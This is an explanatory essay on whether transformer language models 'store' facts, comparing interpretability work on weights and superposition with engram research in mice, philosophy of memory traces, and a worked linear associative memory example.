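# Do transformers store facts? Whether "storage" and "memory" are the right words for distributed computation

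## What "storage" and "memory" mean, and what a transformer does

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", such a model will almost always continue with "Paris". During training, an algorithm adjusted the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make it better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. At some point "Paris" became the likely continuation, without any programmer entering the fact. Researchers usually say that the model has "stored" the fact and "retrieves" it from "memory" when someone asks.

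The words "storage" and "memory" come from libraries, computers and the psychology of human memory. They suggest that a fact has its own location and that it is retrieved in the same form in which it was put in. Either suggestion might be true of a transformer. Understanding what would make either one true requires knowing roughly how a transformer gets from a prompt to an answer.

### From the prompt to "Paris"

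The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "City" is probably a single token, while a rarer word like "Eiffel" may be split into two or three. Each token has a number that selects a row in a large table. The row is a vector, which here means a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model. This step is a literal lookup, but the table has a row for each token, not for facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is.

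Each token now has its own vector, which is updated by each layer in a stack. Every layer has two parts, and one of them, attention, moves information between tokens. At the last token, "of", an attention head (one of several units working in parallel) scores that token and each one before it, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends information from those tokens in those proportions. The vector for "of" initially contains nothing about towers, and information about "Eiffel" can reach it only through attention.

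The other part is the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"; some papers say "feed-forward layer"), which processes each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give its classic form:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector. The matrix $W_1$ turns it into a much longer vector, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ changes the values in that vector (in the original design, it replaces negative numbers with zero), and $W_2$ brings the result back to the original length. The two matrices and the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ are all weights. Newer models use more elaborate versions of both parts but keep the same basic structure.

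Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, and for this reason researchers call the running vector the residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector after $L$ layers is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

that is, the row from the table plus everything that the layers have added along the way. At the top, as *VISIT* (2023), a paper on visualising the flow of information through transformers, describes for models like GPT-2, the program multiplies the last token's vector by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" gets a high one, and every other token gets at least a sliver.

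We can use the sum to calculate how much each layer contributed to "Paris", which is often informative. But each term depends on the total that came before it. A late layer may add a great deal towards "Paris" only because an early layer's output triggered it, so a layer that contributes a large share of the sum does not necessarily hold a large share of the knowledge.

### Weights and activations

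A transformer computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights (the table of rows and all the matrices), which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations (the running vectors, the attention proportions, the values inside an MLP layer) belong to one input and can be discarded afterwards. Suppose a model answers "Paris" on Monday and again on Friday, with nothing from Monday's conversation in Friday's prompt. Whatever connects both answers to the training documents must be in the weights, because the only other thing that lasts is the general design of the network, which is the same in a freshly initialised model that has learned nothing.

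Still, before a prompt arrives, no computation about Paris is happening in the model. The model has a set of numbers that gives that answer when this prompt is run through it. A philosopher might call this a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. People disagree about whether the disposition deserves a more specific description.

"Memory" has several other meanings in computing that are not at issue here. It can refer to the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, or to the activations that serving software caches for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Chat products with a "memory" feature save text from old conversations and put some of it back into the prompt. *Tracr* (2023), a paper on transformers produced by a compiler instead of by training, describes the residual stream as "a type of memory" through which earlier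 layers pass information to later ones. These meanings all concern text or activations. Hardware memory does hold the weights, and each weight has an address on a chip, but that does not mean each fact has one.

### More directions than axes

Finding a fact in the weights is much harder because most neurons (the values in the middle of an MLP layer) don't stand for one recognisable thing. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

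A flat sheet of paper has room for two axes at right angles. If two features have an axis each, reading one tells you nothing about the other, but a third feature has to point somewhere in between. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to pass five features through two dimensions, and varied how often the features were present. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

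This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a full-strength signal along one also registers at about 31% on each neighbour. A threshold can filter out these weak readings as long as only one feature is present. But if the first and third are present together, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along the second, which is absent. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Spaces with more dimensions have much more room. In $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

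The term "superposition" is used often, but it is uncertain how much superposition occurs in real language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their findings from toy networks would carry over. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which neurons responded to several things even though there were enough neurons for each thing to have its own. Superposition is therefore one possible explanation for the mixed responses that researchers observe in neurons.

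An older idea about overlap concerns weights instead of activations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* entry describes networks in which the traces of different experiences are "piled together" in the same set of connection weights, so that one weight helps to carry many contents. This can happen without superposition in the first sense. Even if a network gave every feature a direction at right angles to all the others, each weight could still take part in many associations. The overlap in the weights matters more directly to the question of storage.

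### Four things "stored" can mean

The weakest claim, *retention*, is that training changed the weights in a way that affects later answers. Much of what people retain goes no further than this. *Breaking from the Past* (Hirst, 2022), an essay on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, borrows Bartlett's comparison with a tennis stroke. Practice changes the player in a lasting way, yet few people would say that the player stores old strokes and retrieves one. The player makes each stroke on the spot, to suit the ball and the position of the sun, and no place in the player's head holds a particular past stroke.

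*Location* is the stronger claim that a restricted part carries one fact and not others. For example, the height of a bicycle saddle records the rider's leg length. One clamp sets that height, and moving the clamp changes the record without affecting the brakes or gears. But the saddle's height affects the rider directly, without any part of the bicycle looking it up.

In *lookup*, a cue selects an entry and something reads the entry out. A teacher uses a mark book this way, finding a pupil's name and reading the grade next to it, such as a B. The essay that earned the B can't be recovered from the mark book. That would take a *copy*, such as a photocopy, from which the original content can be recovered in close to its original form.

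Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because they don't always imply the ones before them. Someone who knows a poem by heart has a copy by this definition, since the words can be recovered in full. But the same person may be unable to produce the third verse without running through the first two, which makes for poor lookup, and the existence of the copy doesn't show whether it occupies a particular place in the brain.

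The main alternative to lookup and copy is *reconstruction*, which means producing an answer anew from a cue and general learned structure, without reading out a stored version of the answer. Reconstruction is compatible with retention, since the general structure has to come from training and has to last. Almost nobody disputes retention for transformers. With random weights, "Paris" is about as likely as any other token, and training makes it far more likely without changing the design of the network.

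The serious disagreement starts with where knowledge is located. Barez and colleagues describe searching for the components that matter to a piece of knowledge as a standard first step in many studies, based on the hypothesis that certain information concentrates in certain places. They explain that this search can mislead because transformers usually have more weights than they strictly need, and the same information may be present in many components at once. A component that strongly affects the answer may be a small part of what produces it.

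A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. A common method, probing, trains a small separate program to read some property from those activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might make it possible to work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word. To learn whether the model uses what a probe can read, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes. Even this test isn't enough to locate a single fact, because a change that alters the answer about the Eiffel Tower may alter many other answers too.

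Lookup is also disputed. Some defend it by reading MLP layers as tables of keys and values, but it could be false even if location were true, as the saddle shows. As for copy, it isn't obvious what the original would be for a fact like the Eiffel Tower's city. The training documents presumably mention the city in thousands of different sentences, and the fact is not any one of them. The claim is much clearer for a particular text, such as a song lyric, because one can compare the output with the original.

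### The storehouse and its critics

Psychologists argued about whether human memory is a kind of storage long before anyone asked the same about transformers. In 1690, John Locke called memory "the storehouse of our ideas". His contemporary Robert Hooke took the idea more literally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooke thought ideas were material bodies of definite size, each with its own location in the brain, and that a separate mechanism looked them up.

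Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy*, traced the storehouse metaphor through a century of laboratory work. In the typical experiment, people study a list of words and the experimenter later counts how many they can produce. Remembering HAT and forgetting GUN earns the same score as the reverse, and most studies of free recall ignored wrong words. Koriat and Goldsmith contrast this with the correspondence metaphor, under which we judge memory as we would judge a witness in court, by whether the report matches what happened. On this view, forgetting is more a drift away from the truth than a loss of items.

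They conceded that perhaps no investigator still held the strict storehouse view, but thought it continued to shape research. Something similar seems likely with language models. Few people would defend Hooke's picture as a description of the weights if pressed, yet researchers who estimate how many facts a model "holds" are counting items, just as the list experiments did. The two metaphors are mainly about how to assess memory, though, and neither settles the mechanism, because a well-run filing cabinet would score highly on both.

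The classic evidence for the mechanism comes from Bartlett's experiments, published in 1932. Cambridge students read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale whose content and style were strange to them, and then repeatedly reproduced it from memory. In the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (1995 reprint), Bartlett says they usually made a first attempt after 15 minutes and further attempts at growing intervals. The story's form quickly became fixed when students recalled it often, but it could keep changing almost indefinitely when the gaps were long. *Repeated reproduction* (Mercier and Kalampalikis, 2019) reports that the versions got shorter and that events shifted towards what was familiar to the students' own social group. Students also added details. Many recalled that the tale took place on an island, which it never mentions, and some remembered a character foaming at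 the mouth, when in the story "something black" comes out of it.

These experiments were loose by present standards, and for decades nobody managed to replicate their central result. Bergman and Roediger (1999) replicated it in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* by testing people after 15 minutes, after a week, and, for those they could reach, after six months. The share of distorted material rose with the delay, and at long delays people added new content.

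A store that loses some of its contents would explain the omissions. The additions are harder to explain, because the original had no island to store. They count most strongly against the idea that memory keeps a copy, but they leave room for traces of some kind. Bartlett himself was willing to go on talking of traces, provided they were thought of as changing along with a person's interests. He also didn't think accurate recall was impossible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a constructed memory need not be false. This limits what we can infer from answers alone. The correct answer "Paris" is no evidence of lookup, since reconstruction can also produce it, and a wrong city would be weak evidence of reconstruction, since lookup can also return the wrong entry.

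Hirst thinks neural networks finally made Bartlett's idea precise. In such a network, no node or group of nodes is the memory of John breaking a window. A cue sends activity through the whole set of weights, and the memory is what comes out. The encyclopedia entry quotes Bechtel and Abrahamsen (1991) as saying that, as a result, there is no difference within a single network between reconstructing an earlier state and making up a new one.

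That fits the transformer described above fairly well, with its lasting weights and passing activations. But those networks were distributed by assumption, and nothing in the way a transformer learns rules out a small region used mostly for one fact. Half of Bartlett's theory also has no counterpart in a model whose weights are frozen. In people, the organised residue of past experience, which Bartlett called schemata, keeps changing between one recall and the next, and Hirst cites more recent findings that recall itself can alter what it draws on. Frozen weights don't change between questions or as a result of answering them. The other half of the theory, that an answer is produced when somebody asks, does apply to the model.

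Hirst also draws a contrast about location: a single item can be deleted from a hard drive without damaging the rest, whereas brain damage, he writes, may erase many memories but does not erase single ones. An experiment could disprove this, and neuroscientists are in effect testing it when they look for the engram, the lasting physical change left by an experience that makes later recall of it possible.

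## The search for memory traces in the brain

The German zoologist Richard Semon coined the word "engram" in 1904, when nobody had a way to find one. *Engram Memory Encoding and Retrieval* (Szelogowski, 2025) gives his definition in English as "the enduring though primary latent modification in the irritable substance produced by a stimulus". The "irritable substance" is living tissue that responds to stimulation, and "latent" means that the change usually makes no difference to what an animal does until part of the original situation returns and acts as a cue. Semon called what happens then "ecphory". He thus distinguished the trace from the act of remembering, roughly as one distinguishes a transformer's weights from its activations.

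The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent about three decades looking for the location of memory traces in the brain. He trained rats to run mazes, cut into or removed parts of the cortex (the brain's outer layer), and tested the rats again. If a maze habit had its own spot, removing that spot should abolish the habit, and removing any other should leave it intact. Instead, the damage to the habit depended mostly on how much cortex Lashley removed, and very little on which part. In his 1950 review, *In Search of the Engram*, he reported finding no such spot and wrote, half joking, that the evidence almost made him conclude that learning was impossible.

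Lashley's experiments were evidence against one view of where memories are located, in which a trace fills a single patch of tissue and has no backup. They did not cast doubt on retention itself, since the rats had obviously learned the maze. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own turns, so a rat that loses one of these can fall back on the others. A trace might also consist of scattered cells with many unrelated cells between them. Removing a piece of cortex would then remove a few cells from many traces, but probably not all the cells of any one trace. To find such a trace, Lashley would have had to select cells by what they had done during learning instead of by where they were, and no method for this existed.

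Most neuroscientists now think memory traces are scattered in this way. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) treats it as accepted that long-term memories depend on subsets of neurons throughout the brain, which probably fire together each time.

### Switching a memory on with light

The missing method, optogenetics, uses proteins from a single-celled green alga that swims towards light. According to Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026), these proteins, called channelrhodopsins, open a channel through the cell membrane under blue light and let charged particles in. Karl Deisseroth put the gene for one of them into rat neurons, and in 2005 his team showed that flashes of light could make the neurons fire with millisecond precision. He shared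 the 2026 Nobel Prize for the technique with the two discoverers of the proteins.

Deisseroth was also a co-author of the experiment that first used light to bring back a particular memory. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used mice whose recently active neurons made channelrhodopsin unless the mice had the drug doxycycline in their food. The team could therefore choose when to label cells by changing the food. They studied the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2–4% of the main cells are active when a mouse is in any one place.

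The mice first got used to a harmless box while on the drug. The team then took them off it for two days and gave them foot shocks in a different box, so that the cells active during the shocks became sensitive to light. With the drug back in their food, the mice returned to the harmless box and behaved normally until the light came on. While it was on, they froze about 15% of the time, a sign of fear.

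That is much less than the roughly 60% typical of mice returned to a place where they received shocks. One likely reason is that many cells unrelated to the shocks had been labelled during the two days off the drug. When the mice had only one day off the drug, freezing under the light rose to about 25%. Lighting both sides of the brain instead of one raised it to about 35%, which the team considered almost as high as in the shock box itself.

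Several control groups rule out simpler explanations. Mice that had the same training without shocks ended up with about as many light-sensitive cells as the shocked mice, but light didn't make them freeze. Light also had no effect on mice whose labelled cells carried only a fluorescent marker, so the light by itself wasn't frightening. The most informative group explored an open field while the labelling was on and received shocks elsewhere after it was off. These mice had both light-sensitive cells and a fear memory, but the cells had been labelled in the open field, not where the shocks occurred, and light produced no significant increase in freezing.

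A year later, the same laboratory used such cells to create a memory of something that never happened. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, let mice explore a box in which nothing bad happened and labelled the active cells. The next day they gave the mice shocks in a second box while shining light on the cells from the first. Back in the first box, the mice froze more than usual, although they had never received a shock there. They didn't freeze in a third box. Control mice without light-sensitive cells did not show the effect, and neither did mice that received no light during the shocks.

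The false memory resembled a real one in other ways. Like the true memory, it activated the amygdala, a region involved in fear. When the team repeated the procedure with two connected chambers, the mice avoided the chamber whose cells had been activated by light during the shocks. The false memory also seemed to compete with the true one, because mice given the light during the shocks froze less in the box where they had been shocked than mice shocked without it.

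This result is stronger evidence than the 2012 one that the labelled cells are related to a particular place. Light that merely triggered fear would make a mouse freeze wherever it was. Here the mice were tested in the first box without light, and they still distinguished it from the third.

The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The sets of cells active in two different boxes overlapped by about 1% in the dentate gyrus but by 30% in CA1. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may distinguish places less by which cells fire and more by when. If so, even a complete list of the active cells would not fully describe a trace there.

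### Traces that survive amnesia

Learning strengthens some synapses, the connections between neurons, but the strengthening lasts only if the cells make new proteins soon afterwards. Drugs that block protein production just after training therefore cause amnesia, and many researchers concluded that the trace had never become permanent. In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT, which had also run both earlier experiments, tested this conclusion by causing amnesia with one of these drugs, anisomycin, and using light to activate the cells that had been active during training. According to Hoshiba and colleagues, the dose was high enough to prevent the lasting strengthening but low enough for those cells to become light-sensitive.

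A day after the shocks, the drugged mice froze much less in the shock box than mice that had received salt water. The next day, in a different box, the team turned on the light, and both groups froze equally. The recovery ended when the light went off, and the drugged mice still showed amnesia when they returned to the shock box on the third day.

The team also examined the cells directly. In undrugged mice, the labelled cells had stronger synapses and more dendritic spines (the tiny outgrowths on which neurons receive most of their excitatory input) than their neighbours. Drugged mice showed neither difference. But in both groups, labelled cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to labelled cells in the next region than to unlabelled ones. Tonegawa's group therefore proposed that the pattern of connections carries the memory, and that strong synapses mainly help ordinary cues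 retrieve it. The amnesia wasn't complete, so some of the strengthening may also have survived.

Researchers call a trace of this kind, which light can activate but natural cues can't, a silent engram. Silent engrams can also form without drugs. Mice, like people, forget most of what happens to them in infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers labelled cells when mice received shocks at 17 days old, and light on those cells made the mice freeze at 63 days, long after they had forgotten. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* describes mice trained so weakly that they could no longer retrieve the memory a day later. When light activated the trace, the mice again spent more time exploring an object that had moved than one that hadn't, as if they remembered where it used to be.

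Forgetting therefore doesn't show that a trace is gone. An animal that fails every ordinary memory test may still have a change in its brain that would allow recall if something activated the right cells.

### Shrinking the synapses of one skill

Making cells fire doesn't show whether the changes at their synapses matter. To test this, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues at the University of Tokyo built a protein that collects in dendritic spines that have recently grown and shrinks them under blue light. Larger spines generally have stronger synapses, so the light weakens recently strengthened connections and has little effect on their neighbours.

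The team reported the results in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (2015). They trained mice to balance on a rotating rod, then shone light on the part of the cortex that controls movement to shrink the spines that had grown during training. The mice lost much of what they had learned. The skill on the rod was unaffected when the team instead labelled and shrank spines that had grown while mice practised another task using the same area of cortex.

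Hoshiba and colleagues, who include one of the experimenters, report that in one layer of the motor cortex, learning remodelled only about 15% of spines, in about 16% of neurons. The team also compared practice on the rod with practice on a balance beam, which exercises the same hind legs. The two tasks used many of the same neurons, but more than half of the spines that grew during practice on the beam had not grown during practice on the rod. Looking only at whole neurons would have made the two skills seem to overlap much more than they did.

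*The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that light disrupted the skill when applied immediately after training or one day later, but not two days later. The experimenters proposed that the spines labeled on the second day had grown spontaneously, not because of the training.

This comes close to a counterexample to Hirst's remark that brain damage does not erase single memories. Ordinary damage may not, but a tool that targets synapses by their history can apparently disrupt one skill and spare the rest. "Erasure" may still be too strong a word. The mice in Tonegawa's laboratory had also lost the strengthening of their synapses and showed no ordinary sign of the memory, yet shining light on the right cells brought it back. To show that the skill on the rod was gone and not just silent, someone would have to activate the same neurons artificially and find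 that none of the skill returned.

### Four criteria for an engram

These experiments suggest four criteria for calling something an engram: specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity. *Specificity* requires that the change belong to one experience and not to others, which rules out cells that respond to everything and general effects such as alarm. The mice that had explored the open field provided a test of specificity. *Reactivation* requires that the same cells become active again when the animal remembers naturally, which rules out cells that happened to be active during learning but play no part later. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* describes a study in which amygdala neurons active during fear training became active again at recall, and more of them did so in mice that showed more fear.

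Even this could be a by-product of remembering. *Sufficiency* rules that out by requiring that artificially activating the cells produce the memory, as in the experiments with light. *Necessity* requires that recall suffer when the cells or synapses are disabled, which rules out cells that can trigger a memory but make no difference to ordinary recall. The spine experiment tests necessity. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* summarises another such test, in which mice showed less fear when researchers used light to silence the labelled cells during recall.

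"Sufficient" and "necessary" have weaker meanings here than in logic. Hoshiba and colleagues define a necessary factor as an absolute requirement, but then say that in biology a factor counts as necessary if manipulating it interferes with the result. By the weaker standard, cells are necessary if silencing them reduces freezing by a third. Strictly, sufficiency would mean that the labelled cells produce the memory without help from anything else, but the light only causes freezing in a mouse whose amygdala, muscles and everything in between are intact.

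Meeting one criterion also doesn't guarantee meeting another. Liu and colleagues pointed out that the cells they studied might be sufficient without being necessary, because the hippocampus has several parallel circuits and a memory blocked in one may be recalled through another. Researchers have since turned these criteria into algebra for the weights of language models.

### What the cells hold

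A set of cells could pass all four tests without containing what is remembered. Similarly, pressing a doorbell brings someone to the door, nobody comes if the bell is broken, and each flat has its own bell, but the bell doesn't contain the person. Liu and colleagues think the dentate gyrus cells represent only the place, and that fear of the place requires a link to the shock, which the brain makes in the amygdala. The review on neuronal selection likewise suggests that the labelled cells may work by activating amygdala neurons that hold this link.

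Freezing also reveals little about what a mouse remembers. It shows that the mouse is afraid, and researchers can infer which place it fears by comparing how much it freezes in different boxes. They can't tell from freezing whether the mouse recalls the colour of the walls, so these experiments provide no evidence that the brain stores a copy of the experience.

Location has become more complicated too. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* describes experiments that used light to stimulate several regions in search of further engrams. The researchers had to try different rhythms, because 20 flashes a second works well in the dentate gyrus, while 4 a second works better in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex. Researchers now use the term "engram complex" for all the connected groups of cells across the brain that take part in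 one memory. Szelogowski notes that Semon had already imagined something similar. Each group is a restricted set of cells, so the evidence supports a kind of location. But no group is the whole trace, and apart from a few places like the dentate gyrus, the groups for different memories may share many cells.

Traces also change over time. Szelogowski describes recent work in which neurons of a new engram in CA3, the region that receives signals from the dentate gyrus, became more excitable over the first day after learning. Other studies found that fewer of the original cells take part in recall as time passes, which Szelogowski interprets as a refinement that keeps similar experiences distinct. The review of the dentate gyrus reports the opposite change. As new neurons form there in adult mice, the engram becomes less specific, and the mice come to fear other places too. When researchers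 prevented new neurons from forming, memories stayed precise. It isn't obvious how these findings fit together, though they may concern different stages of a memory.

The traces in these mice change, as Bartlett thought any traces would have to. "The engram" of an event is therefore a series of states, and researchers observe only one of them in an experiment.

### Gallistel's demand for a code

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel thinks most neuroscientists have been looking for the wrong kind of memory trace. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), written with Adam King, he starts from what animals need to remember. A desert ant that has wandered in search of food can run almost straight home, so something in its nervous system must keep track of how far it has gone and in which direction. Later computations must be able to use these quantities. Gallistel concludes that memory needs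 a code, in which a physical state stands for a definite value, and some form of address, so that the rest of the system can find that value.

Of the four senses of storage, this is closest to lookup. Gallistel doubts that synapses can provide it, because a synapse's strength depends on many past events at once, and nothing could recover a particular distance or duration from it. He suspects that the real store consists of molecules inside neurons.

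Those who place memory in the connections can reply that a code only has to be usable by the cells that receive the signals. Hoshiba and colleagues describe how this could work. Synaptic strengths determine which neurons fire next when a given group becomes active, so a cue starts activity along one route rather than another. A synapse has its effect by being part of that route, without any mechanism fetching its value. The connections that survived in the amnesic mice fit this account well. In artificial neural networks, too, weights can carry specific information into later computations without any part of the program interpreting individual weights.

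But the mouse experiments don't really test Gallistel's claim. A mouse needs very little information to freeze in one box and not in another, and almost any physical change could carry that much. Gallistel's argument is about exact quantities that an animal combines with others it learned at different times. Deciding between the two views would take a similar experiment on memory for a distance or a duration, in which changing the trace changed the remembered value by a predictable amount.

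### Is "storage" a conceptual mistake?

Some philosophers think no experiment could show that brains store memories, because the idea itself is confused. Trumbull, in *Memory is not stored in the brain*, argues that storage is only a metaphor and that neuroscientists assume the localisation they set out to prove. They can correlate brain activity with reports of remembering, but this no more shows that memories are stored in the brain than the correlation between footprints and walking shows that walking is stored in footprints.

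This would be a good objection if the evidence were only correlational, but Liu, Ramirez and their colleagues turned cells on and observed what the mice did, and the Tokyo group shrank synapses and watched a skill deteriorate. These interventions changed behavior, whereas making footprints in the sand does not make anyone walk. Trumbull is right that no such experiment explains what it is like to remember something, but we don't need to explain that to claim that a memory depends on a lasting change in certain cells.

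The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to the word "storage". In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that to remember is to retain knowledge, that knowledge is something like an ability, and that people retain abilities without storing them anywhere. Their argument works well against storage as lookup or copying, but less well against storage as retention, since a lasting ability presumably has a lasting physical basis.

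The philosopher Norman Malcolm went further in *Memory and Mind* (1977) and denied that we need a lasting basis to explain remembering. *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces* (De Brigard, 2020) reconstructs his argument. Suppose you say that a boat capsized last week, and someone asks how you know. You answer that you saw it happen. This is a satisfactory causal explanation, but it mentions nothing that happened inside you between last week and now. Malcolm thought philosophers inferred that traces exist because they disliked the idea of a cause acting across a gap in time. The inference fails if ordinary explanations are satisfactory without anything to fill that gap.

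De Brigard replies that Malcolm considered only cases in which someone remembers. Suppose your friend Mary stood next to you, saw the boat capsize as clearly as you did, and now can't recall it. You both saw it, so having seen it can't explain why only you remember. Something must have differed between you and Mary in the time after the boat capsized and before you were asked about it. De Brigard suggests, among other possibilities, that somebody gave Mary an amnesia-inducing drug straight afterwards. He compares this with two people who swallow cyanide, of whom only one dies. To explain why the other survived, a doctor has to refer to what happened in their bodies after they swallowed it.

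Tonegawa's laboratory in effect carried out the experiment on Mary, using mice. Two groups received the same shocks. One group then received a drug, and only the other group showed the memory in the shock box. Any explanation of this difference has to mention what the drug did to the treated mice's brains in the meantime. De Brigard thinks of causes in this way, as things one can change to change the outcome.

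De Brigard's argument establishes less than the word "trace" has often implied. Malcolm defined a trace as something that helps to cause the later memory, keeps the content of the experience unchanged, and has a structure that matches what the person remembers. De Brigard defends only the causal part, and notes that other philosophers have rejected the other two, some because the content may be reconstructed at recall. Even the causal part becomes harder to apply if many events have changed the same connections, a difficulty the philosopher Sarah Robins has raised about distributed traces.

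## Several associations in one set of weights

Robins's difficulty, that many events may have changed the same connections, already arises in a memory with only four weights. A linear associative memory is a matrix that turns one list of numbers, the key, into another list, the value. Suppose that one key stands for the Eiffel Tower and its value for Paris, and that another key stands for the Colosseum and its value for Rome:

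$$k_1=(0.6,\;0.8)\rightarrow v_1=(1,\;2)\qquad\quad k_2=(-0.8,\;0.6)\rightarrow v_2=(3,\;-1)$$

The numbers are arbitrary, except that each key has length one and the two keys are at right angles. To put a pair into the memory, we multiply each number in the value by each number in the key, which gives a small table written $vk^{\top}$. Then we add the tables for the two pairs:

$$W=v_1k_1^{\top}+v_2k_2^{\top}=\begin{bmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1.2&1.6\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}-2.4&1.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-1.8&2.6\\2&1\end{bmatrix}$$

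To recall the Eiffel Tower's city, we multiply $W$ by the tower's key. The top number is $-1.8\times0.6+2.6\times0.8=1$ and the bottom number is $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$, which is exactly Paris. The Colosseum's key gives $(3,-1)$, exactly Rome. The reason is that

$$Wk_1=v_1(k_1\cdot k_1)+v_2(k_2\cdot k_1)=v_1\times1+v_2\times0.$$

The dot product in each bracket measures how much two keys overlap. A key overlaps completely with itself and not at all with a key at right angles to it, so Rome contributes nothing to the answer about the Eiffel Tower.

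Yet each of the four weights mixes both associations. The 2.6 in the top right corner, for example, is 0.8 from Paris plus 1.8 from Rome. Setting it to zero turns Paris into $(-1.08, 2)$ and Rome into $(1.44,-1)$, and setting any of the other three weights to zero also makes both answers wrong. A researcher who damaged one weight at a time, much as Lashley removed pieces of cortex, would find no weight that served only one association.

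### The same memory in other coordinates

So far we have described each input by two numbers along fixed axes. We could equally describe it by how far it points along $k_1$ and how far along $k_2$. In these coordinates the Eiffel Tower's key is $(1,0)$, the Colosseum's key is $(0,1)$, and the same memory becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&3\\2&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

In this second table, the left column is Paris and the right column is Rome, so emptying the left column removes Paris and leaves Rome untouched. Both tables describe the same memory, since they give every input the same output. But each association appears to have its own place in the second table, while both appear to be spread over all the weights in the first. Whether an association is "spread out" or "in one place" can therefore depend on the coordinates.

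We can't always choose the axes freely. In the middle of a transformer's MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes there would change what the layer computes. But little in the design singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a search for facts that checks them one by one may be using the wrong axes.

We had to know the keys already to find the right coordinates here. Putting in two quite different pairs, $(1,0)\rightarrow(-1.8,2)$ and $(0,1)\rightarrow(2.6,1)$, would have produced the same $W$. Any two perpendicular keys of length one can produce $W$ when paired with the right values, so we can't tell from its four numbers which pairs somebody actually put in.

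With the key and the value, we can remove one association exactly:

$$W-v_1k_1^{\top}=\begin{bmatrix}-2.4&1.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

The Eiffel Tower's key now returns $(0,0)$, and the Colosseum's key still returns Rome. This operation changed every weight but affected only one association, whereas setting a single weight to zero affected both. To remove the association, we needed to know its content rather than its address. Researchers who edit facts in language models use a version of the same algebra.

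### What a third association does

Now we add Big Ben, with the key $k_3=(1,0)$, and London, with the value $v_3=(0,1)$. The table for this pair has a single nonzero entry, so adding it only raises the 2 in the bottom left corner to 3. All three answers are now wrong:

| Cue | Correct value | Recalled value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 2) | (1, 2.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| Colosseum | (3, −1) | (3, −1.8) | (0, −0.8) |
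| Big Ben | (0, 1) | (−1.8, 3) | (−1.8, 2) |

Big Ben's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's by 0.6 and with the Colosseum's by −0.8. Each recalled value is the correct one plus the other values, weighted by these overlaps:

$$Wk_j=v_j+\sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

No choice of four weights would avoid this. Big Ben's key equals $0.6k_1-0.8k_2$, so any matrix that gets Paris and Rome right must return $0.6v_1-0.8v_2=(-1.8,2)$ for Big Ben. Sutton (1998) quotes the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky on this problem in *Philosophy and memory traces*, a history of such theories from Descartes onwards. Smolensky wrote that when a memory of this kind holds many structures at once, undesired ones can easily intrude during recall.

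London is the only association confined to a single weight, and the only one that disturbs the others. Paris and Rome are mixed in every weight but don't affect each other. At least in this memory, whether associations are independent depends on whether their keys overlap, and having a separate weight is neither necessary nor sufficient.

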